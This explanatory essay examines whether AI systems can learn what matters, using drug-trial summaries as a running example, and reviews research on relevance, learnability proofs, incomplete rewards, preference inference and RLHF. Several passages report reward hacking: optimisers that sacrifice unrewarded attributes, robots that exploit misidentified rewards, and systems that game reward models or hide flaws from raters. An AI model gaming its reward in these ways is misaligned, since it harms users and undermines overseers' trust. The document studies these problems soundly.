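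Gödel's theorems limit what can be proved within a given formal system. They don't show that mathematicians recognise the remaining truths by a process that a computer couldn't carry out, so the comparison with Gödel doesn't show that relevance can't be computed.

Jaeger and colleagues make a stronger argument when they distinguish simulating a process from the process being a computation. Computers forecast storms, but a storm isn't a computation. But a developer who wants good summaries, like a forecaster, mainly needs the output to be right. The summary of the drug trial has to include the right facts, whether or not the program finds them the way a physician would. If programs can approximate relevance realization, as Jaeger and colleagues allow, she can get much of what she wants. Their argument doesn't show how often the approximation would fail, which might be in one summary in ten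 or one in a million.

Their argument about goals is stronger. A program can take its goal from the patient, but if neither she nor the training data reveal what she wants, a program with nothing at stake has no concerns of its own from which to guess. A physician can guess from her own concerns, although she may be wrong.

### Software built on the theory

Relevance realization also inspired the design of R3CON, a program that answers questions about collections of documents too large for a language model to read at once (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026, *Realize What Matters*).

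R3CON first has a language model summarise what each document contributes to the question. The model then rereads each document alongside the first-round summaries of all the others and writes a new summary. R3CON withholds the model's earlier summary of that document because it might mislead the model. Finally, the model chooses a structure for the information, such as a table, fills it in from the documents and writes code to work out the answer.

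Theologitis and colleagues illustrate this with Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, a novel made up of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. Their example question is how many people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there, and who they were. One cutting reports that a ship, the *Demeter*, has arrived in a storm with an unidentified corpse lashed to the helm. On its own, this is a sad story about a shipwreck. But in the ship's log, the captain records his crew disappearing one by one, and finally his plan to tie his hands to the wheel. A reader who knows the log can tell that the corpse is the captain's, and that all nine people aboard are dead.

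The summaries that R3CON produced fit this story fairly well. In the first round, its summary of the cutting mentioned a dead helmsman but didn't identify him, and its summary of the log had the captain still alive at the last entry. After the second round, both summaries had the captain dead at the helm. So the program had detected the corpse on the first reading, and rereading added the man's identity and a correct count of the victims. It found all 13 victims in the novel, which none of the nine rival systems did.

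R3CON also beat its rivals on two benchmarks of questions about large collections of documents. It answered 70.6% of questions correctly on CorpusQA, about 20 percentage points ahead of the strongest rival, and 37.4% on Loong, 8.4 points ahead. Nearly all the systems ran on the same fairly small Qwen model. On Loong's legal questions, R3CON only matched the best rival, at about 24%.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came much closer to R3CON's score when it used a larger model. Given only a folder of documents and the question, it scored 70% on CorpusQA with Claude Sonnet 5, against 71% for R3CON. It cost 3.7 times as much to run, so R3CON's design saves money, but a system can evidently score about as well without it.

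It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from rereading. When the researchers removed the first stage, accuracy fell by 18 points on CorpusQA and 13 on Loong. But they report that using fewer rounds lowers accuracy only slightly. With a single round, the model summarises each document without knowing what the others contain, and considers them together only when it fills in the table. Much of the benefit may come from summarising with the question in mind, which researchers were doing long before R3CON.

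These gains neither confirm nor refute the philosophical claim. R3CON is an algorithm, so its success is hardly evidence that relevance realization isn't one. Its success isn't evidence against Jaeger and colleagues either. They already accept that algorithms can approximate relevance realization, and the benchmarks supplied a fixed question and a fixed set of documents, so someone had already reduced the problem to a small world before the program started.

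### A proof about learning from data

Van Rooij and colleagues' argument is about how long computation takes. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, n. A method that takes n² steps needs 3,600 steps for an input of size 60. If the method takes 2ⁿ steps, the same input needs more than a billion billion, which would take a computer that does a billion steps a second about 36 years. An input of size 100 would take it about 40 trillion years.

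To find out whether learning from people is tractable, van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her data are free of errors and consist of pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. Each situation is n digits long. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

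Pr[ A(s) ∈ B_s ] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the score she would get by choosing behaviours at random. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Her method only has to find such a program with probability δ(n), which can be as small as the margin.

Suppose there are 16 possible summaries of the drug trial and a good physician might write any of four of them. A program that chooses at random is right 25% of the time. If ε is 0.01, Dr. Ingenia's program only has to be right 26% of the time. The proof covers even approximations this poor, so a developer can't avoid its result by aiming only for an approximation.

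Van Rooij and colleagues call Dr. Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning. Their "Ingenia Theorem" is that this task is intractable, or more precisely NP-hard. This means a fast method for it would also yield fast methods for a large family of problems that computer scientists have failed for decades to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such methods exist.

The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n digits and y is a single digit, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts y from x every time, or no short program is right with a probability above

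1/2 + 1 / 2^(n^(1−c)),

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. The extra term quickly becomes negligible as n grows, so in the second case no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to tell which case it is. That sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable.

The argument then runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose there is a fast method M for AI-by-Learning.
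2. Give M the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as what a person did in it.
3. Test the program that M produces on new pairs. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program does noticeably better than a coin, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that it doesn't.

If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly find a program that does better than chance, given enough attempts. If not, there is no such program for M to find. Either way, the answer is very likely to be right, so M would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no fast solution exists, M can't exist.

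Van Rooij and colleagues accept that programs can master narrow tasks with a fixed set of possibilities, such as chess. They apply their result to human thought as a whole and to broad abilities, such as language and reasoning, that deal with an unlimited range of situations. They argue that any system people build soon to imitate these will be a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations, however good it looks. Judging what is relevant to any question anyone might ask seems to be one of these broad abilities.

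### Human data or any data

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the problem is in step 2. M was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives it pairs that could have come from any process a computer can sample from quickly. A method could learn very well from people and still fail on those pairs, and we could then conclude nothing about Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof works if M must succeed on data from every such process, but then the theorem shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

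Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the task of judging whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. Every step still holds, because none of them used any fact about people. The proof would then show that nobody can feasibly learn the easy task of telling light pictures from dark ones.

Human behaviour has many regularities. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and physicians' summaries of trials nearly always mention the main result. A learning method can use such regularities through its inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. For example, networks designed to detect local patterns in images learn to recognise photographs unusually well, though they would have no advantage on random data.

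Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, because actual engineers have worse data and fewer methods than Dr. Ingenia. Guerzhoy replies that they made her task easier in those respects but may also have made it harder by requiring her method to work on sources that have nothing to do with people.

A better defence of the theorem would be that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes patterns as hard to learn as any. Someone could encrypt messages with a secret key, and no learner could predict the result. Guerzhoy doubts that this defence works. People mostly carry out known algorithms, and the patterns become easier to learn if the data include the steps. If the data leave out a secret key, the learner does fail, but the failure is uninteresting. This reply seems right for summaries, since a physician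 deciding what to tell a patient isn't trying to be unpredictable.

None of this proves that a machine can learn human judgement, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. A proof that it can or can't would need a mathematical description of how people behave, which nobody has.

Narrowing the aim, for example to summarising drug trials for patients, doesn't by itself avoid the difficulty. A forty-page report is roughly a million binary digits long, and 2ⁿ is already unmanageably large when n is 100. Regularities may still make the task feasible. Trial reports have standard sections, patients ask many of the same questions, and a physician who has explained one drug's danger to the liver will explain the next one in much the same way. Developers can test whether these regularities are strong enough by checking how well a model predicts physicians' choices for reports it hasn't seen, as Wu and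 colleagues did with readers' ratings of questions. A good result would be evidence about that field only. Patients with advanced cancer may accept side effects that a heart patient would refuse, so developers would need to retest a model trained on summaries of heart drug trials before using it for cancer drugs.

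## What reward functions leave out and behaviour does not reveal

A model that predicted physicians' choices perfectly would also copy their mistakes. A developer who wants better summaries than physicians write has to reward the qualities that make a summary good. She can list them herself, but she may forget one. She can also try to infer them from what people do, but people often act in ways that don't get them what they want.

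### A reward that omits the liver injury

Suppose a longer summary of the heart-drug trial has 300 words to divide among the benefit, the method and the liver injury, and its true value is

√(words on benefit) + √(words on method) + √(words on injury).

The square roots make each additional word on a subject worth less than the one before. The best summary gives each subject 100 words, for a value of 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. If the developer forgets the injury and rewards only the first two terms, the system can raise its reward by moving words from the injury to the other subjects.

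| Benefit, method, injury (words) | Measured reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 20 | 30 |
| 125, 125, 50 | 22.4 | 29.4 |
| 150, 150, 0 | 24.5 | 24.5 |

Most of the loss in true value comes late. Cutting the injury section from 100 words to 50 lowers the true value by only 0.6, but cutting the remaining 50 words lowers it by 4.9. An incomplete reward can even help at first. A draft with 200 words on the injury and 50 on each of the other subjects has a true value of 28.3. Moving words out of the injury section raises that to 30 before it falls to 24.5, so a developer who checked the results early would think the reward was working.

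*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people care about. They want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs, and the reward counts only some of the attributes. The paper proves that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could earn more by shifting resources from it to an attribute the reward counts, so it wouldn't have finished optimising.

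That may not be a disaster, since some attributes matter so little that their minimum is nearly good enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that the loss has no limit if moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility u, the possible states worth at least u must form a compact set, meaning one that includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Then for any u, however low, and any attribute missing from the reward, there is a threshold B such that if the attribute can fall below B, full optimisation brings true utility down to u or lower. The condition holds, for example, when utility is a sum of separate terms, extra resources spent on any one attribute bring less and less benefit, and costs meet some technical assumptions.

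The summary can't give the injury fewer than 0 words, so fully optimising this reward can't take the true value below 24.5. The loss can still be large. If words on the injury counted ten times as much, the true value would fall from 120 to the same 24.5.

The limit also depends on the square roots. If the true value were the sum of the natural logarithms of the word counts, each halving of the injury's word count would subtract the same amount from it. With a floor of one word, the true value would fall from 13.8 to 10.0, and lowering the floor towards zero would increase the loss without limit. Words come in whole numbers, but many things people care about have no such obvious floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the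 community. If the reward counts any two of these and omits the other two, optimising it eventually leaves total utility lower than at the start.

### Repairing an incomplete reward

One remedy in the paper is to make the system leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. If the summary starts with 150 words on the benefit, 50 on the method and 100 on the injury, the system can only move words between the benefit and the method. It ends with 100 words on each, and the true value rises from 29.3 to 30. But the system has to know what to leave alone, and the developer hadn't thought of everything that mattered. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when the unmentioned attributes are numerous and unknown.

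Another remedy is to keep changing the reward. At each check, the developer rewards the attributes that would currently add the most value for the resources used. Suppose the summary has 150 words on the benefit, 100 on the method and 50 on the injury. One more word on the benefit would add about 0.04 to the summary's value, compared with 0.05 for the method and 0.07 for the injury, so she rewards the method and the injury. The system then takes words from the benefit, and she has to step in before it takes too many. This guarantees an improvement only if the system works slowly compared with her checks and doesn't waste resources. If the system could destroy a great deal of an attribute the reward omits for a tiny gain in reward, it might do so before she reacted. In that worst case, the best she can do is switch it off immediately.

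Combining the remedies works better in theory. The developer rewards the attributes with the most and the least to gain, holds the rest fixed, and repeats. In the last example, she would reward coverage of the injury and the benefit and hold the method at 100 words, and the system would reach the ideal split in one step. More attributes would require more rounds, but under the paper's assumptions the process converges on the best possible state.

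Both ways of updating the reward still depend on a judgement of importance, because someone has to notice that the injury needs more space. The developer has replaced a complete statement of what matters, made in advance, with a series of smaller judgements about actual summaries, which people may find easier to make.

She could also optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting optimisation power to reduce the risk from badly specified objectives. In the table, stopping halfway would have kept 29.4 of the original 30 points, but someone who saw only the measured reward wouldn't know when to stop.

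A reward can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses rewards that give some credit for a step towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward, but the system then has to spend a long time elsewhere before it can return. If the intermediate step earns even a small reward, the system can get a higher average reward by staying there. A model that earned points for clarifying questions could likewise keep asking them and never write the summary.

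### A patient who ignores the warning

If developers can't list everything that matters, they might infer it from behaviour. Suppose a patient scrolls past the liver warning in her summary and doesn't book the blood test it recommends. She may not care about the risk, in which case the next summary could leave the warning out. Or she may care a lot but have missed the warning, in which case it should go at the top.

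Seeing her do this again doesn't help to distinguish these explanations if both predict it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a general proof. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. Together these produce her policy π, which specifies what she would do in every situation:

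p(R) = π.

An observer may know an agent's policy π perfectly and still not know its reward function R. For any R, some planner p produces the same behaviour, because a planner can be as irrational as necessary. For example, the observer could claim that the patient wants liver damage but is bad at getting it.

The usual response to having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By that measure, these three accounts of the patient do very well:

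1. She wants nothing, and her planner produces her actual behaviour whatever she wants.
2. At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and she always does what she wants most.
3. At every moment she wants to avoid exactly what she does, and she always does what she wants least.

Any explanation that reproduces her behaviour has to contain enough information to generate it. These three explanations contain little more than that, so almost no other explanation can be simpler. Simplicity also can't determine the sign of her preferences, because for any explanation that fits her behaviour, another fits equally well in which her preferences are reversed and she acts against them. Written as a program, the second explanation is barely longer than the first.

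A sensible account of her would probably be more complex, because it has to specify how she makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a person's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of such effects for each person and each product. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is more complex but do not prove it, and they call the claim a conjecture. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible account was a single symbol.

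Nobody would seriously believe that the patient wants liver damage. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people rule out such explanations by using "normative assumptions", which behaviour alone can't supply. People often agree about what someone else wants and where she went wrong, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions.

### Assumptions that would settle the matter

Suppose that half of all patients care about their livers, and that those who care always book the test if they notice the warning, while the rest never book it. If the warning is on the last page, where only 10% of readers notice it, the probability that a patient who doesn't book doesn't care is about 53%, so the developer learns almost nothing from her behaviour. If the warning is at the top, where 95% notice it, the probability is about 95%.

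The developer could therefore move the warning to the top and see whether the patient books the test. If she does, the developer can conclude that she cared all along, provided her preferences didn't change in between. Eye-tracking could show whether she looked at the warning on the last page, which would make the estimate of who notices it more reliable. But with either experiment, the developer must still assume that people who notice a danger they care about tend to act on it. Without that assumption, the developer can't rule out that the patient always does the opposite of what she wants.

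Asking a person what she values would also help, if she answers honestly and understands herself. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. They also consider looking inside the decision process. In their example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want money and think her cards are good enough to win, or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Someone who could read the algorithm in her head might see which estimate she used, but only after working out what its symbols meant.

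The same ambiguity affects summaries that people write. Some of the writers who left harms out of the abstracts in Bernal-Delgado and Fisher's sample may have judged them unimportant, and others may have overlooked them or had reasons to hide them. A model can be trained to imitate the abstracts without distinguishing these cases, but a developer who wants to correct the writers' mistakes has to distinguish them, because only deliberate omissions are evidence about importance.

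### What a rater believes about a summary

A physician who rates a summary without reading the forty-page report can't tell what the summary omits. If it leaves out a liver injury, her high score may mean only that she thought the summary was complete. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what a rater believes about an AI system's behaviour and using this to interpret her feedback. They are concerned with systems more capable than the people who supervise them, such as one that writes code with a vulnerability the rater doesn't detect.

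One approach distinguishes the features an output has from those the rater believes it has. Suppose a physician rates summaries of two drug trials out of 10. She hasn't read the report of the first trial, which tested a heart drug, and she gives 8 both to a complete summary and to one that leaves out a liver injury. She has read the report of the second trial, and she gives 8 to a complete summary and 3 to one that leaves out a similar injury. If the developer assumes she knew about both omissions, her ratings seem inconsistent, because only one omission lowered her rating. If the developer knows which report she had read, the ratings are consistent. An omission she knows about lowers her rating by 5 points, so the incomplete heart-drug summary should probably get 3 as well.

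This correction works because the physician noticed an omission at least once. If she had never noticed any, her ratings would be the same whether she considered omissions harmless or terrible. Lang and Forré work out how much of this ambiguity remains and when it disappears. Roughly, it disappears if any two sets of values that predict the same ratings, given the rater's beliefs, also assign the same actual worth to the outputs.

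Developers will rarely know exactly what a rater believes, so Lang and Forré also define a looser condition, under which a broader model of the rater's beliefs is good enough if it can represent what the exact model would. They suggest building these belief models with foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models, but haven't tested the idea. It seems promising for summaries, because a language model could compare a summary with the full report and estimate which omissions a physician would detect. But if it overestimates what she notices, it will treat her mistakes as preferences, and she can't easily correct it because she doesn't know what she missed.

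### Rewards that latch on to the wrong feature

Even when raters notice everything relevant, a reward model can learn the wrong reason for their choices. Tien, He and colleagues studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) with three simulated robots, one reaching for a target, one feeding a patient and one scratching an itch. They knew the true reward for each task and used it to generate 52,326 comparisons between pairs of attempts. They then fitted a reward model to the comparisons and trained a robot to score highly on it.

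| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth. Moving the spoon past the mouth made this difference negative and raised the score further, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast, partly because speed and reward had been slightly correlated in the training data.

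The accuracy figures are high because the test pairs resembled the training pairs, but optimisation then produced behaviour unlike either. This limits how much a developer can learn by testing a model's predictions on trial reports that were not in its training data. A model may predict physicians' choices between ordinary summaries very well and still give its highest score to an unusual one that no physician would want.

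Missing information also lowered performance. In a separate comparison, the feeding robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe the food and 4% when it couldn't. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the task didn't require that information. But the reward model needed it to learn why some attempts were worse than others. Without it, the model gave weight to irrelevant details such as the angle of a joint. Similarly, a reward model with no record that a patient drinks heavily might attribute her physician's preference for mentioning the liver injury to some difference in wording.

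Removing irrelevant features from the data helped in the reaching task but not in the feeding task, where the model had misused a relevant feature. In one preliminary test, penalising the robot for straying from the training data made the results worse. These were small networks learning from artificial comparisons, so the success rates don't carry over to language models, but later researchers have found related problems in those models.

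### Newer tests and remedies

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language-model judges on pairs of answers that differed in one feature, such as length, use of lists, jargon, vagueness or flattery. The models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, their choices differed from people's on more than half of the pairs. A reward model that favours jargon would be particularly harmful in summaries for patients, since it might lead a system to go back to writing "hepatotoxicity" instead of "liver damage".

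Researchers have tried to remove such biases by making the model respond to the causes of quality and ignore features that merely accompany them. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides earlier work of this kind into methods that reduce the influence of irrelevant features and methods that increase the influence of relevant ones.

Crome, a method from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), teaches a reward model both what matters in an answer and what to ignore. A language model first lists the attributes that ought to matter for a question, such as accuracy. It then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. To teach the reward model what to ignore, Crome also pairs two answers with an unrelated question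 and labels them a tie. For example, two summaries of a heart-drug trial are equally useless to someone who asked how to repair a bicycle, so the reward model shouldn't prefer the longer or tidier one.

Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%. It also did better when the reward model chose the best of many generated answers, and the advantage lasted as the number of answers grew. The second result is more relevant given Tien and colleagues' experiment, because a larger set of answers is more likely to include one that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

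Crome's list of relevant attributes comes from a language model. If the list omits rare harms, the training isn't designed to make the reward model more sensitive to them. Srivastava and colleagues also assume that the relation between an answer's relevant attributes and its true reward would stay the same with a different rater. That is reasonable for arithmetic but doubtful for trial summaries, since physicians can disagree about how much a rare injury matters. Which attributes are relevant can also depend on the reader, since a technical term may be superficial to a patient but usefully precise to a cardiologist.

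*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead changes the reward model's internal representation, separating the information that should determine the reward from features such as length and style. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first looks for biases by explaining one reward model's choices on 50 pairs of answers, which revealed six patterns that a system might exploit. GPT-4o then added such patterns to rejected answers without changing their substance, and the researchers trained reward models to keep rejecting the altered answers. Three reward models improved on two tests of bias and largely kept their general accuracy. But someone still had to decide that the six patterns were biases and not legitimate preferences.

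People can provide some of this information by explaining their preferences. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), a person who compares two robots' movements also gives a reason, such as that one robot picks up the large box. Training then ties the preference to that reason instead of to every difference between the movements. The resulting reward models confused causes with coincidences significantly less than those trained by competing methods. A physician could write "I prefer this summary because it mentions the liver injury", which would supply some of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a bare preference leaves out. Reasons help less when she can't say why one summary is better, or when the reason she gives isn't why she preferred it.

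## Learning from human comparisons

Most developers rely on thousands of choices between pairs of outputs to show what matters, without asking raters for their reasons. Researchers tried this on summaries early in the development of large language models, so there is good evidence of what a model can learn about importance from choices alone and what it misses.

### From choices to a reward

Suppose a physician reads two summaries of the heart-drug trial, A and B, and picks one. A reward model gives them scores, r(A) and r(B), and predicts that she will pick A with probability

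P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model.

Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss to be minimized is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the physician's choice. If she picked A and the model scored A higher by 1, the loss is 0.31. If the model scored B higher by 1, the loss is 1.31, so training makes a larger correction.

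The gap between two scores therefore reflects how reliably people choose one summary over the other, not how much better it is. If every physician slightly prefers A for its neater opening sentence, the fitted gap will be very large. But if 60% choose A because B omits the liver injury, and the rest choose B for its style, the gap will be small, however serious the omission.

The developer then trains the summarising system to score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from where it started:

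R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ].

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the system being trained writes summary y of report x, and π₀ is the same probability for the original system. With β at 0.05, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.23 points for a summary that has become 100 times more likely. This keeps the system's output fairly close to the kind of text that people judged.

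### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied this method at OpenAI to Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries, and collected 64,832 comparisons. They defined a good summary as one that conveyed the post faithfully to someone who could read only the summary, which gave every labeller roughly the same reader to imagine.

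The instructions listed six qualities, beginning with whether the summary captured the essence of the post and ending with its style. Qualities higher on the list generally counted for more, but the instructions gave no firm rules for trading one against another. Labellers were expected to learn to make these trade-offs "through practice and feedback", much as Polanyi's medical student learned to read X-rays. The researchers trained labellers on shared examples, explained some of their own choices, answered questions in a chat room and dismissed the worst performers. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries, labellers also wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post might miss.

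Two labellers agreed on 72% of comparisons in the training data, compared with 50% expected from guessing. On a subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. When the researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%. Evidently, people could resolve much of the disagreement by pointing out something the other had missed, although colleagues may also give way to each other in conversation. Taking the majority of three labels brought labellers closer to the researchers, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more pairs.

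People preferred the summaries of a model trained on comparisons to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the posters' summaries. Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information they included. The models trained on comparisons did better on every quality that labellers rated, especially coverage. For a post by a nervous young man, the imitating model's summary said that he was going to the beach with a girl he had met a few days earlier. The summary from the model trained on comparisons mentioned that this was his first ever date and that they would be cycling there.

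This is some of the best evidence that comparisons can teach a model what is important without anyone defining importance. But the trained models had also learned to write longer summaries, which can cover more. Differences in length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over its counterpart trained by imitation. With length held constant, people still preferred the larger model's summaries to the Reddit authors' about 65% of the time. The Reddit authors' summaries were also easy to beat, since the Reddit authors weren't professional writers and had no particular reason to take care.

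The reward model had learned more than a preference for longer summaries. When labellers made small improvements to summaries, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as other people preferred it (84.1%). It also nearly always gave a lower score when someone had swapped the roles of the people in a story. It did worse when the improvement made a summary shorter, scoring the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

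Stiennon and colleagues then trained several systems against an earlier version of the reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for straying from the starting model. Labellers liked the summaries more after light training, but with heavier training their opinions fell while the predicted scores kept improving. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people liked less. The incomplete reward for the heart-drug summary likewise helped before it did harm. When systems were optimised for ROUGE, an older score that counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level, so the learned reward was still the better target.

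### Details that matter only later

A labeller can read a Reddit post in a minute, but a novel takes days. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, avoided this problem by cutting books into passages. Their model summarised each passage, then joined several of those summaries together and summarised the result, and repeated this until a single summary remained. At each stage, labellers compared summaries of the same input, so at later stages they judged them against the earlier summaries rather than the book. Judgements on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much each.

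To test the results, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the final summaries. The best model received 6 out of 7 for just over 5% of its summaries, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people. The model's summaries tended to read like lists of events and often left out important details.

Some of these omissions follow from the method. In a mystery, a detail in the second chapter may become important only in the last one. A good summary of the second chapter, judged by itself, leaves the detail out, and no later stage can put it back. Wu and colleagues also describe themes, such as growing resentment between two characters, that depend on many small hints, each too minor to be included in the summary of its chapter. Training did not correct this, because the reward for each summary depended on that summary alone, so the model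 received no later reward for including a clue that turned out to matter.

The same thing can happen with a trial report. Suppose page 12 mentions that a few patients had raised liver enzymes, and page 31 reports that three patients on the drug suffered liver injuries. A labeller who sees only page 12 would be right to prefer a summary that omits the enzyme finding. That finding matters because of the injuries reported on page 31, just as the two facts about a hidden liver condition had value only together.

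Missing context caused errors as well as omissions. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand in a dance, and the model described it as a marriage proposal. Later models can read a whole novel at once, but developers may still have to split books up for human labellers.

### Readers the reward model can't see

Even a labeller who has read everything has her own needs. Suppose 60% of raters are lay readers who want background explained and 40% are experts who don't. Shown two summaries that are otherwise the same, 60% of raters pick the one with background. The reward model can match this only by giving background a lead of

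ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41.

A system that maximises this reward adds background for everyone, and the penalty for straying from the original system barely changes that. If the original system included background half the time, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of including it by e^(0.41/β). With β at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used in their main runs, the system includes background 99.97% of the time. It would match the raters' 60% only if β were 1. Experts therefore get definitions they don't need almost every time, even though only a modest majority of raters preferred background.

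In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this a problem of hidden context, meaning facts that affect people's ratings but that the reward model doesn't receive. Hidden context can include who the rater is, the day of the week, a lapse of attention, or which of two sets of instructions the rater was following.

Their main example is an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. After the company trains it on users' choices, the assistant mentions the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, while the students who need the grant to afford college lose a great deal. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 point each when the assistant leaves the grant out, and 20% lose 20 points each.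 The average effect is a loss of 3.2 points, assuming a point is worth the same to everyone. But the comparisons record only that 80% of users prefer the version without the grant, so the reward model gives that version a higher score. The same problem arises with rare, serious side effects when most readers don't expect to be affected.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in such cases the reward model's fitted scores rank the options by their Borda count, provided that people compare every pair of options equally often and make enough comparisons. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the alternatives, and it resembles a voting rule of the same name. Ranking by Borda count can produce strange results. Suppose the developer adds a third summary, a clumsily written version of the one without background. Everyone prefers the well-written version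 to the clumsy one. Lay readers still like the summary with background best, and experts still like it least.

| Summary | Share preferring it to each of the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| With background | 60%, 60% | 60% |
| Without background | 40%, 100% | 70% |
| Without background, clumsy | 40%, 0% | 20% |

The summary without background now comes first, although 60% of raters still prefer the one with background. The ranking changed when the developer added an option that nobody would choose, although no rater changed their mind. As a result, the system will leave out the definitions that most of its readers want.

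Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the lay readers pretended to prefer the clumsy version to the well-written one, the average for the summary without background would fall from 70% to 40%, and their favourite would win. Paid labellers have little reason to do this, but some customers may have a reason if a company trains on their choices.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the difficulty of representing human preferences as rewards to the origins of the mathematics. Engineers developed reinforcement learning for problems such as controlling a machine with as little energy as possible, where the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. People's preferences, however, differ and change over time, and giving each output a single score hides this variation.

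### Telling the model who is reading

The obvious remedy is to add the missing fact to the reward model's input. In the earlier notation, the reward becomes r(x, y, k), where k indicates whether the rater is a lay reader or an expert. The model can then learn to score background positively for one group and negatively for the other. This solves the problem in the example completely, provided the system also has this information about the reader when it writes.

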